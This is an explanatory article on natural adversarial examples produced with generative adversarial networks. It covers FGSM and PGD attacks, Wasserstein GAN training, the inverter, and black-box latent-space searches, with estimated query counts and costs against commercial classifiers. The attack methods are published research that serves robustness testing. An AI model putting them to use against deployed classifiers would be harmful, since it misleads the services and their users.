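# Natural-looking adversarial examples from generative adversarial networks, in images and text

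## What norm-bounded and natural adversarial examples are

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or a different output from the one it gave for a similar input. The usual way to make one is to change the pixels of an ordinary image by amounts too small to notice. In response to this method, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) proposed another in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one learns to produce realistic data and the other learns to tell it from real data. They then searched the generated data for an image or sentence that resembles a given input but gets a different output from the model, which they called a natural adversarial example.

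### Small changes to pixels

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For a greyscale image, x is a list of numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels and ten labels, "0" to "9". Training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model assigns little probability to the correct label y.

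The name "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". Random noise did much less harm. Even when they added enough noise to MNIST digits to make them hardly readable, the classifier still got about half of them right, compared with none of the adversarial ones. The definition has changed little since then, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*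 (2026) still describes a small, well-crafted change to a real input.

"Shortest" requires a measure of length, or norm. The l2 norm of a change r is its Euclidean length, √(r₁² + r₂² + …). The l∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel, max |rᵢ|. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white has length 1 in both norms, but shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an l∞ length of 0.1 and an l2 length of 2.8. A norm-bounded attack may use any change whose length is at most a fixed number ε. Under an l∞ bound, every pixel may change by up to ε, so the allowed images fill a box around x.

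Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a very cheap way to pick a point in that box, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so each pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. The attack takes one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed its success to linearity. If a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, a step of ε along the sign of each weight shifts the score by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. With thousands of pixels, this shift can be large even though no pixel moves by more than ε. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.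 They showed the effect on ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.007, about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can store. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25, and a maxout network (a type of neural network) misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

One step along the gradient is crude, because the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took as their main attack, repeats the step many times:

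xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed point if a step takes it outside the allowed set. For an l∞ bound, the projection takes any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε and sets it to the nearest value within ε. FGSM is the one-step case. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the same image from 100,000 random starting points in the allowed set and found that the final losses were all similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better.

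Both formulas contain ∇ₓL, so the attacker needs the model's parameters to compute them. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call this the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, an attacker can observe only the model's outputs, as with a commercial translation service. FGSM cannot be applied to some models even with full access, because they have no gradient to compute. One example is a random forest, which classifies by a vote among decision trees. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made against one network often fool another, even one trained on different images, so restricting attackers to black-box access gives a model only limited protection.

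### The assumption about the label

In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker reuses the original image's label without asking a person what the altered image shows, assuming that a small enough change leaves the true label the same. Szegedy and colleagues state this assumption explicitly for the objects in photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it on the grounds that an 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so it makes no sense for a classifier to depend on them.

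That reason does not apply to ε = 0.25 on MNIST, for which they give a different one. Nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, so people can still read a digit when every pixel value has changed by a quarter of its range. How small ε must be therefore depends on the data, and someone has to judge it.

The label copied from the original image can be wrong even when the change stays within the norm bound. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a change alters what people see in the image but the model's answer stays the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports such images inside the norm bound. The model's answer matched the human labellers' on 60% of the images made by an automated attack and 12% of those made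 by hand. A test that uses the copied labels would count the model's mistakes on these images as correct answers.

### What Zhao, Dua and Singh objected to

Zhao and colleagues were less concerned about the label than about the noise. They objected first that a deployed classifier is unlikely to encounter such inputs, and Goodfellow and colleagues had said much the same of their own examples. That rarity is no protection against an attacker, who chooses the input. But the objection is serious for an engineer who wants to know how a model will handle ordinary variation. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which slight changes in lighting caused errors in automated-driving systems, a weakness that pixel noise would not have revealed.

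They also complained that the noise explains little about the model. Perhaps the best evidence comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s. For this model FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet they remark that a person cannot readily see what that change has to do with 3s and 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues did learn something about models in general from the noise, namely their linearity, but it did not give them an explanation of a particular decision that a person could follow. For contrast, Zhao and colleagues show a digit that a classifier relabels as "2" once the bottom stroke is slightly thicker and the stroke above it thinner, a change that a person can at least describe in words.

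Their remaining complaint concerns text, where changes can't be made as small as a slight shift in a pixel's value. Any edit to a sentence visibly replaces, inserts or deletes something, and many edits spoil the grammar. They report that earlier methods for text often produced ungrammatical sentences or needed human intervention. Researchers have since found a rough substitute for the norm. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) studied attacks that swap individual words, where the size of a change is the number of words swapped. The complaint still holds in a weaker form, because even the smallest change by this measure may not preserve the meaning, and so the label. Swapping one word can turn a favourable film review into a hostile one.

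### Closeness on the data manifold

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring closeness in a space other than pixel space. Filling in 784 pixels at random produces something that looks like static and almost never like a digit. Realistic data lie on a small part of the space of all possible inputs, called the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports experiments in which regular adversarial examples leave the manifold, which supports the complaint that they are unlike real data. The same experiments also found adversarial examples on the manifold, so a model that receives only realistic inputs can still be fooled.

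To stay near the manifold, Zhao and colleagues use two trained networks. The generator G turns a short list of numbers z, the latent vector, into an image or a sentence. The inverter I goes the other way and maps an existing input x to a latent vector from which G should rebuild it. For MNIST the latent vector has 64 numbers, against 784 pixels. They define the natural adversarial example x* as

x* = G(z*), where z* is the z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

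A natural adversarial example comes from taking the shortest step from the original's latent vector that changes the model's prediction. The length of that step is the latent distance, Δz. The pixels can change by any amount, including a large amount if, for example, a whole stroke moves.

The condition compares the classifier's new answer with its old one and does not use the true label, so the method can run on unlabelled data. But an image can then meet the definition even when it has become a different digit and the classifier's new answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small steps keep the class, and they note that FGSM with a large ε has the same problem. However, a bound on pixel changes can at least be compared with 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent, while nobody has a comparable figure for a step in latent space.

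*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses the same name for unmodified photographs that were selected because a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got them wrong. The photographs are collected in a dataset called ImageNet-A. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) also uses the name for real-world images of this sort. These images involve no generator or latent space.

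### Unrestricted examples and the human oracle

One can also drop the starting image altogether. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did so, and their definitions bring the true label back in. They write o for an oracle, a function that returns the label people would give, and O for the set of images on which it is defined, which should be all those that look realistic to people. T is a set of test images. Perturbation-based adversarial examples, the norm-bounded kind, form the set

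Aₚ = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

and unrestricted adversarial examples form the set

Aᵤ = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

An image x belongs to Aₚ if the model misclassifies it and there is a test image x′ within ε of x that the model classifies correctly and that people give the same label as x. Aᵤ requires only that the model misclassify x, meaning o(x) ≠ f(x), so it contains all of Aₚ. It also contains images that are not in Aₚ. For example, Song and colleagues imagine an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign, with a different font and a smaller size, that drivers recognise and a classifier does not. A photograph of this sign need not be close in pixels to any image in the test set.

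Without a starting image, there is no label to carry over, so people have to supply one. Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to label the images. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, designed a contest that also relies on human judges, using pictures of birds and bicycles. An attack succeeds only if the model confidently gives one answer and every judge agrees that the picture is unambiguously the other.

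Zhao and colleagues' examples fall between these two kinds. Each starts from an existing input, like a norm-bounded example, but may end up any distance away in pixels, like an unrestricted one. Song and colleagues regard the method as a special case of their own. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing unrestricted examples on people, also counts attacks limited only in latent space as unrestricted, though it leaves out images made from scratch. Strictly, only some of the method's outputs are unrestricted adversarial examples. Suppose a step in latent space changes a 5 until people read it as a 3, and the classifier also labels it a 3. This is a natural adversarial example by Zhao and colleagues' definition, but it is no adversarial example of any kind by Song and colleagues', because the classifier agrees with people, so o(x) = f(x).

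### Validity, naturalness and closeness

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating validity, naturalness and closeness to an original as one property. An adversarial example is valid if people give it the intended label. It is natural if people take it for ordinary data, rather than something altered or made by a machine. Closeness is measured by distance from the original in pixels, words or latent space, so it applies only when there is an original.

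An adversarial example can be close, valid or natural without being all three. An MNIST digit after FGSM with ε = 0.25 is close to the original in the max norm and still legible, but it is covered in grey speckle that a pen would not leave. The new stop sign is valid and natural but not close to any particular original. Adding "not" to a review may leave it close to the original and natural, but no longer valid. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured validity and naturalness separately, and found that people gave 28% of the adversarial texts a different label from the original's and judged 60% to be computer-altered.

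The word "imperceptible" is used for both closeness and naturalness. Szegedy and colleagues use it for closeness, meaning that a viewer can hardly tell the two pictures apart side by side. Fazlija and colleagues define it in terms of naturalness. People rate how modified a picture looks, and its rating must fall within a set tolerance of the average for unmodified pictures from the same source. A picture could meet this definition while looking quite unlike the one it came from. Zhao and colleagues rely on the GAN for naturalness and on the search for the shortest step in latent space for closeness. Their method doesn't check validity, because they assume that a short step keeps the class.

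## Training the generator and the inverter

Zhao and colleagues train two networks, first a generator and then an inverter, before searching for adversarial examples. Every adversarial example is an output of the generator, so the generator limits what the search can find. The inverter determines where in latent space the search starts. Training either network requires no access to the classifier under attack.

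### The GAN game

During training, the generator G works from random latent vectors z. Its opponent in the original form of GAN is the discriminator D, which outputs the probability that an image is real. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, write the game between them as

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over random latent vectors z in the second. The discriminator's parameters change so as to raise this value, and the generator's so as to lower it. If the discriminator can only guess, with D = 0.5 everywhere, the value is −1.39. If it separates the two kinds of image perfectly, the value is 0.

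Training goes badly when the discriminator becomes too good. The generator improves by following the slope of log(1 − D), which is −D with respect to the discriminator's raw score (before it is converted to a probability). So if the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.001 probability of being real, the generator's training signal is a thousand times weaker than it could be, just when the generator most needs to change. A common fix is to have the generator maximise log D instead, which has a steep slope here, but Gulrajani and colleagues note that even this version can cause problems when the discriminator is good.

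The same problem can be seen geometrically. Against the best possible discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distributions of real and generated images differ. It is 0 if they are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they do not overlap. Image distributions usually do not overlap, because real and generated images each lie on a thin manifold, and two thin surfaces in a space of hundreds of dimensions hardly ever coincide. The divergence then stays at its maximum whether the surfaces are close together or far apart. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) tracked an estimate of the divergence during training and found that it often stayed close to 0.69, even in a run where the images were visibly improving.

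### Moving piles of probability

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced this divergence with the Wasserstein-1 distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. It treats each distribution as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the weight moved times the distance. Suppose that each "image" is a single number. The real data are 1 half the time and 5 the other half, while the generator produces 0 half the time and 3 the other half, so each distribution is two piles that weigh 0.5 each. Moving the pile at 0 to 1 and the pile at 3 to 5 takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 units of work. Moving the pile at 0 to 5 and the pile at 3 to 1 would take 3.5. The first plan takes the least work of any, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is 1.5.

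If the generator improves slightly and produces 0.5 in place of 0, the Wasserstein distance falls to 1.25, reflecting the improvement. The Jensen–Shannon divergence remains at log 2, because no generated number yet equals a real one. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the Wasserstein distance changes continuously with the generator's parameters, and that this is not true of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

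With real images the piles sit in pixel space, and the cost of moving one is its weight times the Euclidean distance between two images. Nobody can compare all possible plans for such data. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used an equivalent formula, the dual form:

W = max over f of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

Here f assigns a score to every possible image, and the maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions, meaning that |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ ‖a − b‖ for any two images a and b. The score therefore cannot change faster than the image does. In the example, f(x) = x is 1-Lipschitz. Its average is 3 on the real data and 1.5 on the generated data, and the difference of 1.5 equals the minimum over all transport plans. Without the Lipschitz condition, f(x) = 100x would give 150, and a steeper function would give even more.

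In a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), a neural network takes the place of f. This is the critic C, which outputs a score of any size instead of a probability. Zhao and colleagues adopt this objective:

min over G, max over C: E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

The critic learns to score real images higher than generated ones, and the generator learns to raise the scores of its images. The score has no upper limit, so it does not level off as a probability does.

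### Keeping the critic 1-Lipschitz

An ordinary neural network is not necessarily 1-Lipschitz, so Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping. After each update, they reset any critic weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearer end of that range. This limits the critic's steepness to some unknown constant K. The formula then gives K times the distance, which doesn't harm training. But they called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to impose the condition. With a wide range, the weights take a long time to reach the limits and the critic trains slowly, while a narrow range can make the gradients vanish in a network with many layers.

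Gulrajani and colleagues showed both troubles in small experiments. In a 12-layer critic, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping ranges they tried. Clipping also pushed most weights to the two ends of the range, and the critic learned functions that were too simple to describe the data. They proposed a gradient penalty instead. The critic minimises

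E[C(G(z))] − E[C(x)] + 10 · E[(‖∇C(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

The first two terms are the WGAN objective with its sign reversed. The last term measures the critic's steepness at x̂, a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one, and grows as the steepness moves above or below 1. The target is 1 because the best critic has that slope along the lines on which the optimal transport plan moves probability. The function f(x) = x in the example has slope 1 everywhere. In practice the optimal plan is unknown, so the method pairs real and generated images at random. The penalty discourages violations of the Lipschitz condition on these lines but does not rule them out, and it does not apply to the rest of the space.

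The penalty makes training more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each on small ImageNet photographs, once with the original GAN objective and once with the penalty. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score, an automatic rating of generated images, exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 5, 147 designs succeeded only with the penalty, 42 with both objectives, and none only with the original. When both objectives worked on the same design, the images were of comparable quality, so the penalty mainly improved stability.

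Zhao and colleagues use the gradient penalty for both of their image datasets, MNIST and a subset of LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene. The subset has 126,227 photographs each of churches and towers.

| | MNIST digits | LSUN churches and towers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 12,288 (64 × 64 pixels, three colours) |
| Numbers per latent vector | 64 | 128 |
| Generator | 3 transposed convolutional layers | 4 residual blocks |
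| Critic | 3 convolutional layers | 4 residual blocks |
| Layers added for the inverter | 2 (4,096 and 1,024 units) | 3 (8,192, 2,048 and 512 units) |

Convolutional layers apply the same small filter across the whole image, and transposed ones also enlarge the image. Residual blocks add their output to their input, which makes deep networks easier to train. Even with the penalty, Zhao and colleagues found that they had to balance the capacities of the generator, the critic and the inverter to keep training from collapsing, although Arjovsky and colleagues had said that a WGAN needs no careful balance between its networks.

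### The inverter's loss

A GAN has no way back from an image to a latent vector. Zhao and colleagues therefore train an inverter I once the generator is ready, by minimising

E‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E[L(z, I(G(z)))]

In the first term, a real image x goes through the inverter and back through the generator, and the loss is the reconstruction error, the difference between x and the rebuilt image G(I(x)). The second term makes the trip in the other direction. It starts from a random latent vector z, generates an image and asks the inverter to recover z. For images, L is the l2 distance between the two latent vectors, and λ, which sets the weight of the second term, is 1. (For sentences, the networks work on the codes of a sentence autoencoder, and L is a Jensen–Shannon distance.)

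The generator trains only on latent vectors drawn from a normal distribution, and such a vector of 64 numbers almost always has a length near 8. With the reconstruction term alone, the inverter could map x to a vector of length 20 that still reconstructs it fairly well. The search would then start in a region where the generator had practically no training, and nothing would ensure that its outputs there looked natural. The second term pulls the inverter's outputs towards the normal distribution by training it to recover the latent vectors of generated images, which were drawn from that distribution. Because this term uses no real images, it affects their latent vectors only to the extent that the inverter treats real and generated images alike.

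The inverter is built on top of the critic's last hidden layer, so it uses features the critic has already computed. This saves training a second network from scratch to process images. But the critic learned these features to tell real images from generated ones, so they may lack details that do not help with that task, such as the exact slant of a stroke. Zhao and colleagues do not compare this design with a separate inverter.

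### Nearest in pixels and nearest in latent space

Zhao and colleagues use a toy example in a plane to show what the two networks are for. The data lie along a curve, and the classifier's decision boundary is a horizontal line. For an input x below the line, an adversarial example is any point above it. The nearest such point is directly above x, but it lies off the curve, where no data occur. Their method instead searches along the curve and returns a point to the left of x, where the curve crosses the line.

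The difference is easy to calculate on a circle. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the boundary is the horizontal line through the origin, and x is the lowest point, (0, −1). The nearest point on the boundary is the origin, at a distance of 1, but no data lie there. Now suppose the generator turns a single number, the angle, into the point on the circle at that angle. The smallest change of angle that reaches the boundary is a quarter turn, about 1.57 radians, which leads to (1, 0) or (−1, 0). These points are about 1.41 from x in a straight line, farther than the origin, but they are possible data.

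The example assumes that the generator has learned exactly the right curve. In two dimensions, anyone can plot its outputs and check.

### Whether the outputs lie on the data manifold

Zhao and colleagues say their adversarial examples "lie on the data manifold". Strictly, they lie in the set of images that the generator can produce. This set would be the data manifold only if every output were realistic and the generator could produce every realistic image.

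The gap between the critic's scores for real and generated images serves as an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, but it can be far off. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the gap shrank as the images got better, though they warned that a critic of limited size makes it hard to know how close the estimate is to the true distance. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained a critic with the gradient penalty on two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs each, for which an exact calculation gives a distance of 41.21. The critic received 300,000 updates, far more than it gets between two changes of the generator in a real GAN. Its estimate, corrected for the critic's steepness, was still about ten times too small.

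Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, explain how a WGAN can train well even when it estimates the distance poorly. The generator uses only the gradient of the distance, which gives the direction in which each generated image should change. The researchers built pairs of distributions for which they knew both the distance and its gradient. None of the methods they tested estimated the distance accurately in high dimensions. But on face images of 64 × 64 pixels, the size of Zhao and colleagues' photographs, the gradient penalty recovered the direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means perfect agreement. They did not run these tests inside GAN training, so the gradient may be less accurate there. Still, an accurate gradient seems the best explanation of why the generated images look good.

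A more accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance may not even be desirable. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained a WGAN with the c-transform, a different method that accurately measured the distance between small batches of faces, but the generated faces were blurry. *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (2019) had already reported that the most accurate method did not produce the best-looking images. Stanczuk and colleagues blame the pixel distance used in the Wasserstein formula. In small batches, a generator that returned photographs from the dataset would score worse than one that returned a few blurred, average-looking images, because an average is moderately close to everything. Kwon, Kim and colleagues disagree at least in part. In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021), they report both an accurate estimate and competitive images on MNIST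 and two other datasets of small images. If Stanczuk and colleagues are right, though, the method for finding natural adversarial examples was designed to avoid pixel distance, yet its generator is realistic partly because training fails to minimise a pixel distance properly.

None of these tests measures coverage, the share of realistic images that the generator can produce. A generator can lack coverage even when each of its outputs looks fine, a failure known as mode collapse. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, measured coverage using the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. In general, if there are N equally likely possibilities, a sample of about √N items is likely to contain a duplicate. Arora and Zhang generated batches of faces, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each, and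 checked these by eye for near-duplicates. With DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that the generator could make at most about 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set. The duplicates weren't copies of training images, so the generator had not simply memorised the data.

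Arora and Zhang did this to test a theoretical result that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect when a generator makes only a limited number of images. Consistent with that result, the variety of faces grew roughly in proportion to the size of the discriminator. They also tested ALI, a GAN trained together with an encoder, which is a network much like the inverter. Duplicates became likely only in batches of about 1,000, which suggests that ALI could generate about a million different faces. Zhao and colleagues' inverter is unlikely to increase variety in the same way, because it is trained only after the generator's training has ended.

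Arora and Zhang did not test a WGAN. Arjovsky and colleagues reported no mode collapse in any of their WGAN experiments, and argued that it is impossible if the critic is trained to its optimum. In practice, the critic does not reach its optimum. Arjovsky and colleagues gave it five updates for each generator update, and Stanczuk and colleagues found that even 300,000 were not enough. Arjovsky and colleagues also checked for collapse by looking at samples, and a page of samples can look varied when duplicates only appear among hundreds. A WGAN may well cover handwritten digits better than DCGAN covers faces, since digits vary less, but Zhao and colleagues report no measurement of this. They acknowledge Arora and Zhang's doubts and suggest that other generative models could replace the GAN, as diffusion models have in later attacks.

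Poor coverage matters less to an attacker, who needs only one realistic image that the classifier gets wrong, than to an engineer who is testing the classifier. If the generator never draws a 7 with a crossbar, the search will find no errors on crossed 7s, however many the classifier makes.

Generated images can also be unrealistic, and not always at random. In a batch of 900 bedrooms from a DCGAN, Arora and Zhang counted 43 images spoiled by the same noise pattern. A neural-network generator is a continuous function and its latent space is connected, so its outputs form one connected set. If real 3s and real 7s form separate clusters, some latent vectors must still produce images in between, which are neither good 3s nor good 7s. Such images may be rare in random samples, so training with the critic does little to correct them. But a search that starts at a 3 and looks for a change in the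 classifier's prediction is likely to pass through this region.

### Reconstruction error

The search starts from the rebuilt image G(I(x)), which already differs from x. The total difference between the original and an adversarial example x* = G(z*) therefore has two parts:

x* − x = [G(I(x)) − x] + [G(z*) − G(I(x))]

The first bracket is the error in reconstructing x, and the second is the effect of the step in latent space. Zhao and colleagues' picture of the digit relabelled "2" compares x with x*, so some of the visible change in its strokes may come from the inverter and be unrelated to the classifier.

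Reconstruction can also change the classifier's prediction. Suppose x is a slanted 7, the inverter and generator rebuild it as an upright 7, and the classifier labels the upright 7 a "1". The rebuilt image already counts as a natural adversarial example with a latent distance of zero, which makes the classifier look as fragile as possible around x, even though the image changed from slanted to upright. The upright 7 may still be a good example of an error, since it is realistic and people would read it as a 7, but the distance is misleading. Zhao and colleagues give no figure for the reconstruction error and do not report how often the prediction changed before the search began.

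As a partial remedy, they suggest fine-tuning the latent vector. The generator stays fixed while an optimisation routine adjusts the inverter's output for each image. They found that this improved the adversarial examples. The optimisation can use the generator's gradients, which the attacker has, so the method still needs only black-box access to the classifier. But fine-tuning can correct only the inverter's mistakes. The images that 64 latent numbers can produce form a thin surface in a 784-dimensional space, and most test images will lie at least slightly off it. Even the best latent vector leaves an error for these images, unless one adds the residual x − G(I(x)) back to the generator's output.

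Since 2018, GAN inversion has become its own research area, much of it focused on StyleGAN, a family of generators for high-resolution photographs. Like Zhao and colleagues, many methods use a trained encoder for a first guess and then refine it by optimisation. Others give each layer of the generator its own latent vector, or adjust the generator's weights slightly to fit a single photograph. The extra freedom makes rebuilt images much closer to their originals. However, it can make searching in latent space less reliable, because a latent vector chosen only for an exact match can lie in a region where small steps no longer produce realistic images.

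## Searching the latent space for a change of prediction

With both networks in place, finding a natural adversarial example is a constrained optimisation problem. Writing z′ for I(x), the latent vector that the inverter gives for the original, Zhao and colleagues want the z that solves

minimise ‖z − z′‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

Without the constraint, the answer would be z′. The constraint makes the problem hard because an attacker with black-box access can check only one z at a time, by generating G(z) and querying the classifier. The attacker can't tell from an unchanged label how far away a change lies or in which direction. An attacker who has the classifier's gradients can follow them back through the generator, as Song and colleagues do with a conditional GAN. Zhao and colleagues sample latent vectors at random instead, so their search also works on random forests and sentences.

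### Searching outwards

Iterative stochastic search, the simpler of the two algorithms, tries short steps before longer ones. It has two settings, the number of samples N and the increment Δr.

1. Record the original label f(x), compute z′ and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random vectors ε with lengths between r and r + Δr.
3. For each ε, generate G(z′ + ε) and query the classifier for its label.
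4. If all N labels equal f(x), increase r by Δr and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the sample closest to z′ among those with a new label.

The samples in each round fill a thin shell around z′. Δr sets the thickness of the shell, and N sets how densely the samples cover it.

In the earlier circle example, the latent space is a single angle and the label changes after a quarter turn, at about 1.571 radians. With Δr = 0.01, the first 157 shells contain no change. The next shell covers angles from 1.57 to 1.58 in each direction, and most samples in it cross the boundary, so the answer is within 0.01 of the true distance. This accuracy depends on having only two directions to try, and a latent space of 64 numbers has far more.

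### Searching inwards

The outward search uses most of its queries on shells where the label does not change. Hybrid shrinking search instead starts with a wide range that probably contains an adversarial example, then narrows it in two phases. The lower limit of the range, l, starts at 0, and the user chooses the upper limit, r, in advance.

Each round of the recursive phase draws N samples with lengths between l and r. If any of them changes the label, the algorithm stores the closest one, lowers r to its distance and resets l to 0. If none does, it raises l to the midpoint between l and r, so the next N samples come from the outer half of the range. The phase ends when the gap between l and r is smaller than Δr.

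Suppose that r starts at 4 and the closest adversarial example in the first round lies at 1.9. The second round then samples between 0 and 1.9. If it finds nothing, the third samples between 0.95 and 1.9, and so on. Eight empty rounds in a row shrink the gap from 1.9 to less than 0.01 and end the phase, whereas the outward search would need 190 rounds to reach 1.9.

A round that finds no adversarial example may have missed one in its range, so the iterative phase searches again below r, moving inwards one shell of thickness Δr at a time. Whenever it finds samples in a shell that change the label, the algorithm stores the closest one and continues from there. It stops after B shells in a row without a label change, or when r reaches 0. With a larger B, the search checks more shells before stopping, and each extra shell takes N queries.

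Zhao and colleagues report that the hybrid search was about four times faster than the outward search and found similar adversarial examples. They used the hybrid search to measure latent distance and the outward search for most of the images and sentences they show.

### The number of queries

Zhao and colleagues give no query counts, but their settings allow an estimate. For images, they used Δr = 0.01 and N = 5,000. Against LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits, the average latent distance was 1.61. To reach that distance, the outward search would pass through about 161 shells and make about 161 × 5,000 = 805,000 queries per digit. For the random forest, with an average distance of 1.24, the same calculation gives 620,000.

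Sentences take far fewer queries, because they reduced N to 100 for text. The average distance for TreeLSTM, the most accurate of their three text classifiers, was 0.26, so the search would need 26 × 100 = 2,600 queries. All of these distances come from the hybrid search. If its fourfold speed-up applies to queries as well as time, the search actually used closer to 200,000 queries per digit and 650 per sentence.

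An engineer testing a small classifier on their own computer may find 805,000 queries acceptable, but sending that many to a commercial service would be slow, conspicuous and expensive. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, put the price of a query to Clarifai, an image-recognition service, at $0.001, so the queries for one digit would cost $805.

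### How good the guarantee is

Zhao and colleagues state that both searches are "guaranteed to find an adversary", meaning one whose distance is an upper bound on the shortest possible distance. This can be true only if the generator can produce an input with a different label. Otherwise, the outward search would run forever. Even when adversarial examples exist, the hybrid search returns nothing if its starting limit is too small, because it never searches beyond that limit.

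If a generator can draw all ten digits, the outward search will almost always find an image that changes the classifier's prediction. But that image may show a different digit that the classifier labels correctly, so the search would succeed even against a perfect classifier. Two random latent vectors of 64 numbers are typically about 11 apart, so an average step of 1.61 is fairly short, but the algorithm allows much longer steps.

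The upper bound can also be loose. Suppose the decision boundary near z′ is flat and lies at distance d. A sample at distance r from z′ is across the boundary only if its direction from z′ has a component greater than d/r perpendicular to the boundary. In 64 dimensions, the component of a random direction along any fixed direction is typically about 1/√64, or 1/8, in size. Even if its direction points toward the boundary, a typical sample would therefore have to be about 8d from z′ to cross it.

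The search does better than this because it needs only one crossing among thousands of samples. At r = 2d, a sample crosses if its component is greater than 1/2, which is true of about one random direction in 90,000. With 5,000 samples in each shell and many shells along the way, the search has an even chance of finding its first crossing by about this radius. If the boundary is at 0.8, for example, the search will probably report a distance of about 1.6. Ten times as many samples would reduce the overestimate only slightly, to a factor of about 1.9.

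The same calculation gives a worse result for sentences. With 100 latent numbers and N = 100, the first crossing comes at more than three times the true distance. The sentence search takes little compute partly because it is less thorough.

Real boundaries are not flat, and a narrow adversarial region is far harder to hit. If the misclassified images occupy only a cone around the shortest step, with sides 30 degrees from its axis, fewer than one random direction in 10²⁰ falls inside it. The search would miss this region and return something farther away. The hybrid search also chooses its directions at random, so it has the same weakness. The size of the overestimate depends on the shape of the boundary, which makes it harder to compare classifiers by latent distance.

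### Following the decision boundary

Random samples around z′ give almost no information until one crosses the boundary. Around a point on the boundary, about half of all small random steps change the label, and each query shows which side of the boundary the step leads to. Adding up the steps that change the label and subtracting those that don't gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For a flat boundary in 64 dimensions, 100 queries are enough to bring this estimate within about 45 degrees of the true perpendicular, a range that includes only about one random direction in 40 billion.

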